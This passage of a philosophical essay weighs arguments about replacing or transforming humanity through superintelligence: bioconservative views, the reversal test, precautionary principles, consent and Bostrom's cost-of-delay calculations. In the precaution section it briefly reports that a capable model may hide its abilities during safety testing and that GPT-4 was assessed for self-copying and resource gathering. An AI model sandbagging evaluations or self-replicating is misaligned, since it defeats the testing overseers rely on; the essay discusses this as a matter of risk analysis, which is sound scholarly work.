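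The bioethicist Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, accuses Torres of claiming, without reviewing what philosophers have written, that they have neglected the subject. His evidence is a count of search results, 259 for one pair of phrases, which doesn't show that any of the texts answers Torres's question. He objects more convincingly to the label "digital eugenics", which Torres applied to a paper by Vilaça and Andrea Lavazza. They had argued that if humanity faced certain and irreversible extinction, it would be better to create silicon successors that preserved something of human value than to do nothing. Because this argument applies only when extinction is already certain, it doesn't call for extinction.

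Vilaça also warns, as he did in an earlier paper with the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar, that superintelligence is a "charismatic" threat, so vivid that it draws attention away from dangers with better evidence. That is a fair point about how to divide our attention among threats, but it doesn't affect whether replacement would be a loss.

### McKibben: when is there enough?

In *Enough* (2003), the American environmental writer Bill McKibben offers a reason to want human life as it is. He begins with running a marathon. His time mattered to nobody else, but the effort was his own. He thinks that if his parents had bought him genes for blood that carries more oxygen, he could never have known how much of the achievement was his. He argues that modern life has already weakened most of the things that once gave people's lives meaning, such as the village, the church and a close connection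 to nature. The individual remains as a source of meaning, and he fears that engineering children would undermine that too.

His other argument is that people in rich countries already have long lives, plenty of food and more comfort than they need, so they could decide the world is good enough. He accepts gene therapy for sick people, but not inheritable genetic changes or machines that outthink us.

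The argument about effort seems to apply equally to natural genetic advantages. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta won seven Olympic medals with a rare mutation that gave him far more red blood cells than his rivals, yet nobody thinks this made his training meaningless. McKibben could answer that no one chose the mutation for Mäntyranta. But then the objection is to parents' control over their children, as Habermas argued, and not to the loss of effort.

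Some evidence also suggests that people can find meaning in doing things that machines do better. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet chess is more popular than ever. People also run marathons even though cars are faster. A superintelligence would leave such pursuits intact because their value lies in doing them. It would be harder on someone who wants to be the first to cure a disease or prove a theorem, since a machine could do it before them.

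Whether people think humanity has "enough" also depends on their own circumstances. Nearly five million children under five still die each year, most of them from preventable causes. McKibben can reply that preventing these deaths takes clean water, vaccines and money, which already exist. This is a good answer for malaria but not for Alzheimer's disease, which affects rich and poor people and has no known cure yet.

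### Agar: good for whom?

Agar's *Humanity's End* (2010) argues against radical enhancement, meaning raising human abilities far beyond anything now possible. He does not object to moderate enhancement. He believes that some values are relative to a species, so an experience worth having for a human may be worth little to another kind of creature, and the reverse. Parents are right to treasure an afternoon building sandcastles with their child, even if a posthuman would find it unbearably dull and would not be wrong to. The parents have a reason not to become people who no longer care about it.

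Bostrom and Ord challenge this view by imagining a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor, debating whether to raise its intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour, and would have missed them all by refusing. Agar can reply that these things are good for us but would have meant nothing to the tribe. The example feels persuasive because we judge it after the change. However, that doesn't make the tribe's refusal right, since it would have deprived their descendants of a great deal.

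Agar would also ask whether a changed person still has what made their life worth living, which is a separate question from whether they are strictly the same person. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* quotes his later distinction between the two questions, in which he calls the first the "evaluative approach" to identity. Someone could remain strictly the same person after an enhancement and still lose everything that made their life worth living.

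Agar's best-known argument is a wager against uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer by a process that destroys the brain. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer can have experiences. If it can, the person who uploads gains a longer and more powerful life, but if it can't, that person dies and is replaced by a machine that feels nothing. Someone who refuses keeps a life that is already good. Agar concludes that refusing is the rational choice.

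Whether he is right depends on the numbers. Let *p* be the probability that uploading preserves the person, *U* the value of life as an upload and *B* the value of the biological life given up. Someone who wants the greatest expected value should upload only if

*p* × *U* > *B*

A healthy person with 40 good years left, who values an uploaded life as much as 1,000 such years, should upload if the probability of success is above 4%. This low threshold weakens Agar's case, but he expects that by the time uploading is possible, medicine will also have greatly improved biological life. If the person could expect 400 good years without uploading, the required probability would rise to 40%. And if human beings have species-relative values, a thousand years as a machine may be worth much less to them than it sounds. But a patient with one year to live would need a probability of only 0.1%, so the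 wager gives dying people little reason not to upload.

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines gradually, as artificial parts take over one small task at a time. Nobody would face a single decision to upload. But if machines can't feel, the person would still slowly disappear, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### Cohen: keeping what exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen also described this kind of gradual replacement. He imagined a man who surveys his remaining flesh, including some of his brain, and keeps replacing defective parts with perfect artificial ones. Cohen called the scene "ghastly". He was an unexpected ally for bioconservatives because he had spent most of his career defending socialism and equality.

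*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a "bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could take its place. Cohen gives two reasons for this bias. A thing may have *particular* value, as the valuable thing that it is, and *personal* value, because of its relation to someone. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates particular value with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed it and used its uniquely fine stone to carve an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view, there is a reason to keep *David* that does not depend on which statue is better. A bride's wedding dress has personal value, since a finer dress would not be the one she was married in.

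Cohen thought both reasons applied to human beings. They are valuable creatures, and, as he put it, "they are us". He wouldn't want to remove all our faults, because a fault such as envy is part of the whole we cherish. Unlike Fukuyama, he doesn't have to show that human nature is better than the alternatives, only that it exists and is valuable.

Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's essays, expresses the bias as a rule. If Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that an existing thing *x* gets, then *y* should replace it only when

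*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

Suppose humanity is worth 100 and has an extra weight of 30. Under Cohen's rule, a successor worth 120 should not replace it, but one worth 1,000 should. The rule therefore protects us from slightly better successors, but not from the enormously better ones that successionists promise.

Bader finds other difficulties. Once a successor exists, it gets its own extra weight, so people who should have opposed the change beforehand would have no reason to regret it afterwards. If the replacement will happen whatever anyone does, both the old thing and the new one count as existing, so the bias favours neither. If Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable were true, it would therefore remove Cohen's objection.

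Bader thinks it would be more promising to treat existing things as having a status that others must respect than to give their value extra weight. We already treat people this way. A doctor may not kill a patient to make room for another, however much happier the second would be. Greater value elsewhere can't override this status, but the status protects only individuals. It therefore doesn't rule out the case successionists need, in which a generation dies out by having no children.

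Other philosophers accept Cohen's examples but explain them differently. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that historical significance can account for many of them, so that *David* is worth more than a better new statue because of its past. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals to the pain of losing things we are attached to. If attachment is the whole explanation, it gives a reason to preserve humanity only while there are people to feel it, and no one would be left to feel the loss if a population died out contentedly.

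### Is it speciesism?

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended what he called "the human prejudice". He argued that human beings are important to us even if they have no importance to the universe. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, he said, we don't need to know anything more about them before we try to save them.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu test this with two more imagined fires in a later paper, *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016). In the first, one can save either a permanently unconscious human or a kindly extraterrestrial with the mental life of a person. They would save the extraterrestrial. In the second, the human also has the mental life of a person, and they think it may be permissible to save the human. Only humans share the history in which our species developed the abilities that make us persons. That could justify some loyalty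 to other humans, as a shared life justifies saving one's brother before a stranger.

This is a reasonable answer to Page's charge, because someone can favour their own kind without believing that others don't matter. But the loyalty is weak. The three philosophers think the basic claims of persons always override it, and they admit that it may turn out to be a bias like racism. If machines became persons, this loyalty wouldn't justify mistreating them, though it might justify declining to hand the planet over to them.

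### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a way to tell whether a preference rests on a reason or on status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. One of their examples comes from a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Customers chose between six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of each group preferred the combination they already had, and fewer than 6% preferred the one the other group had. It is very unlikely that all the customers who preferred their existing combination just happened to have the one that suited them best.

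Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies to anything that comes in degrees, such as intelligence or lifespan. If someone thinks more of it would be bad, we can ask whether less would be good. If they reject that too, they are claiming that the present amount is better than any amount near it. Few of the possible amounts can be, so they need to explain why the present one is. If they can't, we should suspect status quo bias.

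The reversal test doesn't always favour change. Bostrom and Ord agree that making everyone four inches taller would probably bring no net benefit, because doorways, cars and clothes suit people of the present height. They also accept that Sandel may pass the test, since he thinks parents should have less control over their children's traits than they do now.

Life expectancy in the United States is about 79 years. Few people would want to cut it to 69, and the bioethics council that Kass chaired said explicitly that it would not favour shorter lives, though it worried about much longer ones. Someone who opposes both cutting life expectancy to 69 and raising it to 89 has to explain what is so good about 79, which would have seemed very high to Americans in 1900, when the figure was about 47.

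People who prefer humanity as it is might say that evolution has found the right balance. This is a good answer for the size of the heart, because a poor fit would have killed our ancestors. It fails for lifespan, because evolution favours traits that help us leave descendants, whether or not they make our lives go well, and because sanitation and medicine produced most of the rise in lifespan since 1900. Janhonen's *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* suggests that the bias towards the familiar may itself carry some adaptive wisdom. It may, but that bias has also made people resist vaccination, so at most it is a reason for caution.

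They might also point to the disruption the change would cause. Pension systems would have to adjust to another ten years of life, and young people would wait longer for senior jobs. But societies made similar adjustments throughout the twentieth century, and the disruption would happen once, while every later generation would get the extra years. Unknown risks aren't a sufficient objection either, since the unknown effects could be good. The risks would have to outweigh the likely benefits.

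Bostrom and Ord designed a *double reversal test* to deal with all these answers together. Suppose that a pollutant is about to cut life expectancy from 79 to 69, and that a safe drug which slows ageing would restore it to 79. Almost everyone would take the drug. Years later the pollutant disappears, and because the drug still works, life expectancy will rise to 89 unless somebody acts. Lifelong smoking takes about ten years off a life, so people could keep the average at 79 by taking up smoking, but nobody would recommend this. If 89 is acceptable when the pollutant disappears, it is hard to see why using the drug to reach 89 today would be wrong.

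Cohen's principle doesn't justify keeping the present lifespan. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel argues that a preference for the status quo can be fully rational, because existing valuable things may give us reasons to keep them. He opens with the example of Coca-Cola, which replaced its drink with a sweeter one in 1985. Customers protested, and the company brought the old one back within three months. But unlike the old Coke, which people valued as a particular thing, a lifespan of 79 years is only a number. A woman who lives to 89 is still the same woman, and Pugh and his colleagues argue that longer lives preserve what Cohen wanted to keep, since ageing destroys memories and abilities. They compare enhancement to the upkeep of All Souls, an old Oxford college that Cohen loved. It remained the same college after electric lighting was installed, but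 it wouldn't if a glass tower were built in the main quad.

### From ten more years to a singularity

The reversal test works well against objections to ten more years of life but is much weaker against objections to a singularity. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that it is less conclusive for very large changes.

A crude calculation shows why. Suppose the best lifespan is equally likely to be any length up to 1,000 years, and a life is worse the further its length is from the best. Starting from 80 years, a rise to 90 is an improvement if the best length is above 85, and a cut to 70 is an improvement if it is below 75. Rejecting both changes means believing that the best length is between 75 and 85, which has a probability of 1%. A rise to 1,000 years is an improvement only if the best length is above 540, and a cut to almost nothing only if it is below 40. Rejecting both of these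 changes means believing that the best length is between 40 and 540, which has a probability of 50%.

Bostrom and Ord imagine a series of poisons, each followed by a treatment and then a recovery, until people are far more intelligent than today. They ask at which point anyone should have refused, and it may be impossible to name one. But the people in this example live with each change before they make the next, and can stop if they dislike what they are becoming. An intelligence explosion would take away that chance, so the example supports slow enhancement but gives little support to a singularity.

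The arguments that failed to justify keeping the current human lifespan are also stronger when the question is whether to replace humanity. The argument from evolution gains the least. Human traits have adapted to one another, so changing many at once could do damage that a small change wouldn't, but a superintelligence might know how to avoid it. The harms of transition matter far more, because the people who suffer them would not be there to enjoy the benefits. Risk also matters more, because a society may not be able to withdraw a superintelligence as it could a drug.

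On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, the happiness of possible machines gives us no reason to let them replace us. Bostrom and Ord add that a very large enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person they were. However, the person-affecting view would favour a singularity that cured people alive now and left them recognisably themselves.

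Cohen's principle applies to a singularity that replaces human beings, because humanity is a valuable thing and not just an amount of value. The principle can still be outweighed if the successors are good enough. It also gives some support to changing ourselves. Danaher argues in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement* that enhancement may be essential if we want to keep our present values. If machines take over the activities through which people achieve things, moderately enhanced people might keep a role in them that unenhanced people would lose.

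A preference for humanity as it is can be reasonable, but it counts mainly against singularities that end or transform human life for everyone. If people could keep their ordinary lives beside machines and enhanced neighbours, this preference would give them a reason to decline enhancement but hardly any reason to forbid it to others. The roughly 400,000 Amish in North America already live somewhat like this among people with cars and computers. They can do so because they own farmland, their neighbours buy what they make, and courts protect their right to be different. Unenhanced people living beside a superintelligence would need similar protection, and they might have nothing to sell that others would want to buy.

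## Does an irreversible risk rule out the attempt?

People who want ordinary lives could keep them alongside a superintelligence only if building it didn't lead to their being killed or subjugated. Nobody knows how likely either outcome is, and nobody could try again if the attempt went badly. Critics therefore appeal to rules for making decisions under uncertainty, most of which philosophers and lawyers devised with pollution and climate change in mind.

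### Jonas and the duty that humanity continue

Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979. He thought earlier ethics had dealt mostly with neighbours and the near future, because people could do little to anyone else. Technology had since given people power over the whole species and the biosphere, so he thought they needed a new duty to act in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life" (quoted in Bertrand, 2019, *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*).

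In *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, Dinneen (2014) explains Jonas's argument that when forecasts conflict, people should give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss", because technology's effects reach further than anyone can foresee and humanity itself is at stake. Jonas also wanted people to imagine disasters in detail, because they know what they don't want sooner than what they want.

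Critics of this rule object that anyone who always gives more weight to gloomy evidence will end up with false beliefs. But people can act cautiously without believing the worst, as when someone declines to eat a wild mushroom they think is probably edible.

Jonas's strictest rule is that nobody may gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". "Essence" matters to bioconservatives because a singularity that kept everyone alive but remade them would also break the rule. People may stake what is their own, but not everything that belongs to others. The University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)* describes one exception, which is doing so to avert the greatest evil in those people's own interest. A government might risk its whole nation to resist an invader who meant to enslave it. Jonas says the great ventures of technology don't qualify, because people undertake them for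 progress and, at their most ambitious, for an earthly paradise.

Bostrom would dispute that description. In his 2026 blog post *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes a recent paper in which Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". On this view a singularity is a rescue, because about 170,000 people die every day. But ordinary deaths don't threaten humanity's existence, and a child has far more to lose from a failed operation than a dying adult does.

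Jonas's exception would apply more clearly if humanity were likely to die out without superintelligence. In 2020 Toby Ord, Bostrom's co-author on the reversal test, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI. On those guesses, building AI to escape the other dangers makes sense only if its builders first make it much safer.

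Jonas's theory has weak foundations. He argued that living things have purposes, and that a world with purposes is plainly better than one without. Dinneen cites an endnote where Jonas admits that this argument "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible views. Most people share that preference, but Jonas has no proof to offer a successionist who would be content with purposeful machines.

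His politics are also troubling, because he thought a benign tyranny, and even mass deception, might be necessary to prevent ecological disaster. Dinneen reads these remarks as another use of fear, meant to get people to change willingly before somebody forces them to.

### The precautionary principle

Governments have adopted something milder than Jonas's absolute duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a weak and a strong version.

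The weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, where damage may be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Applied to AI, this would stop a government from ignoring a danger merely because nobody had proved it, but it wouldn't require a ban.

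About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the strong version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It says that people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science hasn't fully established cause and effect. Whoever proposes the activity has to show that it is safe. The decision process must be open and democratic, include everyone who may be affected, and consider doing nothing.

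Drug companies can meet a demanding safety standard by running trials, without proving with certainty that a drug is safe. But Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that AI companies can't do the same with present methods. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, a clever model may hide its abilities during testing, and a dangerous one could do harm while still in the laboratory. A drug can't behave differently because it is in a trial. If nobody finds a better method, the strong version amounts to a permanent ban.

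Häggström compares OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023 with the first nuclear test in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their 1946 report, written after the test, found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". OpenAI similarly wrote that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and that the risks needed more research. But by the time of the test, the physicists had settled their question much more firmly than OpenAI had, because they could calculate how fast a fireball loses heat, and nobody has comparable equations for a superintelligence.

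### Choosing the least bad worst case

The maximin rule is one way to make precaution exact. It means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose a successful singularity is worth 10, life without one is worth 1, and extinction is worth 0.

| | If a singularity would go well | If it would go badly |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt it | 10 | 0 |
| Refuse | 1 | 1 |

Not knowing the probabilities doesn't by itself favour caution, because decision rules that don't use probabilities can lead to different choices. Under maximin, people should refuse, because the worst result of refusing is 1 and the worst result of attempting is 0. Under minimax regret, they should choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is attempting. Someone who attempts a singularity and fails loses the 1 they would otherwise have had, while someone who refuses may miss out on 9. But if extinction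 counts as −20, because it also destroys everything later generations would have had, the regret for a failed attempt rises to 21, and people should refuse under this rule too.

Maximin can also be absurdly timid. In the encyclopedia's example, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, even if there is a 99% chance that the second would yield 15. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls:

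1. Nobody has reliable probabilities.
2. The people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that caution guarantees.
3. The options that caution rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

Many people have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, but their estimates aren't reliable. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25% in 2023. Nielsen (2025) devoted a talk to why thoughtful, well-informed people disagree so strongly about the risk. Gardiner's rule applies only when reliable probabilities are unavailable, so a critic who is certain that the risk is 25%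 can't use it, but would already have a strong argument against the attempt.

Nearly everyone finds extinction unacceptable, and the risk of extinction from AI is realistic enough for precaution to apply. Hopster says that precaution shouldn't be a response to every "dreamed-up catastrophe", but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that took this risk seriously. They had little reason to exaggerate the dangers of their own products, except perhaps to make those products sound powerful.

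The condition about gains is the hardest for critics to meet. McKibben, who thinks people in rich countries already have enough, might care little about what a singularity could add, but the parents of a child with a fatal disease would care a great deal. Some philosophers interpret the condition to mean that no gain, however much people want it, could make up for the worst outcome. That version is easier to meet, but it assumes most of what critics want to prove. Refusing the attempt also has to guarantee an acceptable minimum, which it can't do for people already dying or very poor.

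*There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that no single rule captures what people mean by caution, and that several practices from navigation capture it better. A captain in fog can slow down, post a lookout and keep away from the rocks instead of choosing between full speed and staying in port forever. For AI, this would mean building less powerful systems slowly and stopping if they became hard to control.

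### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a rule that gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring good ones. In standard decision theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Buchak thinks a reasonable person may give the better outcomes less weight than their probabilities. For example, someone might multiply a gain by the square of its probability, so that a 50% chance of success counts as 25%.

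If extinction counts as zero and life without a singularity as 1, someone who uses the standard rule would make the attempt only if success were worth more than 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance of success. The cautious person would need it to be worth more than 1/*p*². With a 90% chance of success, those thresholds are about 1.1 and 1.2. With a 10% chance, they are 10 and 100. Even a cautious person might therefore accept a 10% risk of extinction if they thought success would make life twice as good.

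Buchak adds a stricter rule for people who choose on behalf of others. If they don't know how the others feel about risk, they should take only risks that every reasonable person would take. How much this rule forbids depends on how cautious a reasonable person can be. Someone who used *p*¹⁰ would accept a 10% risk only if success made life almost three times as good, and a 50% risk only if it made life more than a thousand times as good. Buchak points out that these differences matter most when people can bet only once. Over a long series of bets, good and bad luck tend to average out.

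*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for precaution than aversion to unknown probabilities. If so, critics don't need to meet Gardiner's condition that reliable probabilities are unavailable. They could object to a singularity even if everyone knew the risk was exactly 10%.

### Can caution forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he writes that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. A rule against such risks therefore forbids every choice. For example, a country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal. Likewise, refusing a singularity could leave people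 to die of diseases that a superintelligence would have cured.

Defenders of the precautionary principle answer that Sunstein attacks a version few of them hold. The philosopher Daniel Steel requires any version to be consistent, meaning that it doesn't forbid the precaution it recommends. A rule against every possible threat to health fails this test, but a rule against building anything with a realistic chance of ending humanity passes, unless refusing to build it also carries such a chance.

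Refusal also keeps the choice open. A society that waits twenty years can still build a superintelligence, whereas one that builds it and goes extinct can't reverse the decision. But waiting also involves an irreversible loss, because people who die during those twenty years can't benefit from a superintelligence built later.

Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, proposed a "proactionary principle" in 2004 to replace the precautionary principle. It treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and requires anyone who wants to restrict a technology to count the benefits that people would lose. More argues that strict precaution would have blocked most past scientific discoveries and that it stops people from learning by experiment.

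He is right about many discoveries. In 1796 Edward Jenner infected an eight-year-old boy with cowpox and later exposed him to smallpox, long before anyone understood why vaccination worked. No modern ethics committee would allow it. But an experiment that could kill everyone is different, because nobody would be left to learn from its failure. Jenner risked one child, and if the boy had died, other doctors could have learned from the mistake.

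Steel also examined cases that critics of precaution had called excessive. In many of them governments had imposed no rules at all, and most of the rules they did impose, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin, cost little and were easy to reverse. This is reassuring about ordinary regulation, but giving up a singularity would be a far greater sacrifice. Climate policy is a poor comparison too. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon argues that unnecessary action on climate would waste money, while unnecessary delay could make the Earth barely habitable. But people would die if cures for diseases were delayed unnecessarily, so critics of a singularity have to count lost benefits, as More demands and Bostrom has tried to do.

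### Who may take the risk?

In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar base precaution on what contemporary societies wish to avoid, so on their view somebody has to ask people what they want.

Häggström illustrates the point with a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. You and two relatives are inside, and the driver asks whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release a new model, although Altman doesn't ask the people at risk. The benefits of AI are much greater than five minutes saved, but the whole world is at risk and nobody knows the odds.

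Some people would accept a larger risk than others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has used the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction someone would accept in return for advanced AI, and gave his own as 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases. An intelligence explosion could produce that many generations of machines quickly.

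A surgeon needs the patient's informed consent, which is a problem for Bostrom's comparison with surgery. Häggström asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't demand every individual's consent. Here he follows the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that informed consent requires a right to opt out. If everyone had that right, a single person could veto any project that affected the public. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström writes that agreement from "a solid majority of the world's population" is a reasonable condition.

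A majority vote may not be enough to justify the attempt. Even if two of the three passengers wanted to jump the gap, the driver shouldn't do it. Democracies expose minorities to danger when they set speed limits or approve airports, but those risks are small, and voters can change their minds later. A failed singularity might leave no voters to do so. A majority vote would make the attempt less unjust, but it would still be unfair to those who voted against it.

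Supporters of a singularity can reply that refusing it also affects people who never agreed to refuse. A cancer patient might accept a 10% risk of death for the chance of a cure, but her consent covers only her own life. We don't normally let people endanger a crowd of bystanders to save themselves, even if they will otherwise die.

### What people say they want

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement signed by many scientists and public figures. The statement, reproduced in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely and controllably. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed it. He writes in *Reasoning through arguments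 against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody knows how to make such a system behave as intended.

The institute also published a poll in which 64% of respondents agreed with its position and 5% supported the status quo. Two earlier polls on superintelligence had similar results.

| Poll | Sample | What respondents supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | 1,118 American voters | Regulation that aims to prevent superintelligence | 63% |
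| ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | A law against developing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever | 64% |

Groups that want stricter rules for AI commissioned all three polls, so the wording deserves a close look. The 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe with people who never want it. The poll therefore shows support for a conditional ban, but not how many people think a safe singularity would still be a mistake. The propositions in the table also don't mention what people might give up, such as cures. In 2025, Gallup did ask more than 3,000 Americans about a trade-off. 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, though the question was about AI in general.

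The United States and Britain have only about 5% of the world's people. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. That question wasn't about superintelligence either, but the gap makes it risky to assume that most people worldwide agree with most Americans.

Critics who use Häggström's argument only have to show that most people haven't agreed to superintelligence, not that most people oppose it. No country has held an election on the question.

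Even public agreement would not answer every objection. If a well-informed majority voted to turn the Amazon rainforest into computers, an ecological critic would still think it wrong.

### Those who cannot consent

Future people and animals can't vote or answer a poll, so nobody could meet a demand for their literal consent. That demand would also forbid refusing a singularity, because refusing shapes their world too.

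Medicine has a similar problem with young children, whose parents decide for them within limits. Under American rules, researchers can generally expose a child to more than a slight risk only if the study might benefit that child directly. Buchak's rule about choosing for others could set a similar limit on the risks we impose on future people. She includes those who will live in the next 200 years or so, and gives their interests about the same weight as ours.

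Extinction is a difficult case for the argument from consent. If a failed singularity killed everyone, no future people would exist to be denied a say, so on a person-affecting view none would have a complaint. The argument works better for people who would be born into a ruined world, or under machines they couldn't control. Jonas avoids the difficulty because he argues for a duty to keep humanity going that doesn't depend on the rights of any particular future person.

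Other writers count the people who would never live. Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of ten billion future lives. Häggström criticises Bostrom's recent paper for leaving out future generations, but he thinks such calculations are unnecessary because the danger to people now alive is reason enough to stop.

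The difficulty about future people doesn't apply to animals that already exist. Jonas wrote that the richness of life on Earth would have a claim on our care for its own sake, even if people could live decently without it. A guardian speaking for wild animals would probably reject a singularity that might take their habitats, because few of its promised benefits are meant for them.

A guardian for farm animals might accept the risk, because people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food and a superintelligence might invent cheap substitutes for meat. The fact that animals can't consent therefore supports conditions on a singularity, such as protected land and an end to factory farming, more clearly than it supports a ban.

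## What do calculations of the cost of delay show?

Anyone who wants to delay a singularity has to count the lives that would be lost by waiting. Bostrom has done this twice and reached nearly opposite results. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. When he counted only people alive now, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he found that they should often accept a high risk of dying in the attempt to build superintelligence.

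### Everyone who might ever live

Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost while starlight goes unused. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people who lived for a century, then every second's delay in settling those galaxies would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could also live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

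Bostrom concluded that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should reduce existential risk before trying to speed up progress. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes a tiny share of what people could do with them, while extinction wastes all of it. If the future could last a billion years, a 1% chance of losing it is as bad as a delay of ten million years.

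An ecological critic may not want to fill the galaxies with people, but the calculation gives a similar result for a smaller future. If humanity could last another million years on Earth, avoiding one percentage point of risk would still justify a delay of 10,000 years.

The argument supports waiting but not permanent refusal. Bostrom also considers it an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never develops advanced technology, because nearly all the lives in his calculation would then never exist.

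### Only people alive now

On a person-affecting view, the trillions of people who might live later do not count morally, because nobody is worse off for never having been born. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view has to balance safety against speed, since living people can benefit from a superintelligence only if it arrives before they die. He works out that balance in his 2026 paper.

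The simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus the median age. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

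(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

This is Agar's wager about uploading, except that one bet covers everybody, including those who would refuse it.

The limit is high because success would add so many years of life. If it added only 20, people would live for another 60 years instead of 40, and the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The limit also falls if people care less about years in the distant future. With the 3% yearly discount that Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the 40 years are worth 18 and the 1,400 are worth 33, so the limit is 44%.

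### How long should people wait?

Most people deciding whether to launch can also choose to delay. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, *p* the current risk of catastrophe, and *k* the rate at which safety research reduces that risk.

A short wait reduces the risk at the rate *kp*. It also lets people live a little longer before they take the risk, which is worth *m*₁ when the prize is a life of 1/*m*₁ years. The cost is that people die at the rate *m*₀, and each of them loses a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *p*. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gain equals the cost:

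*kp* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀)

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, which makes *k* 0.223. With Bostrom's death rates of 2.5% and 0.07%, people should launch when the risk reaches 9.8%, which takes 7.3 years. The formula in his Appendix A gives the same date.

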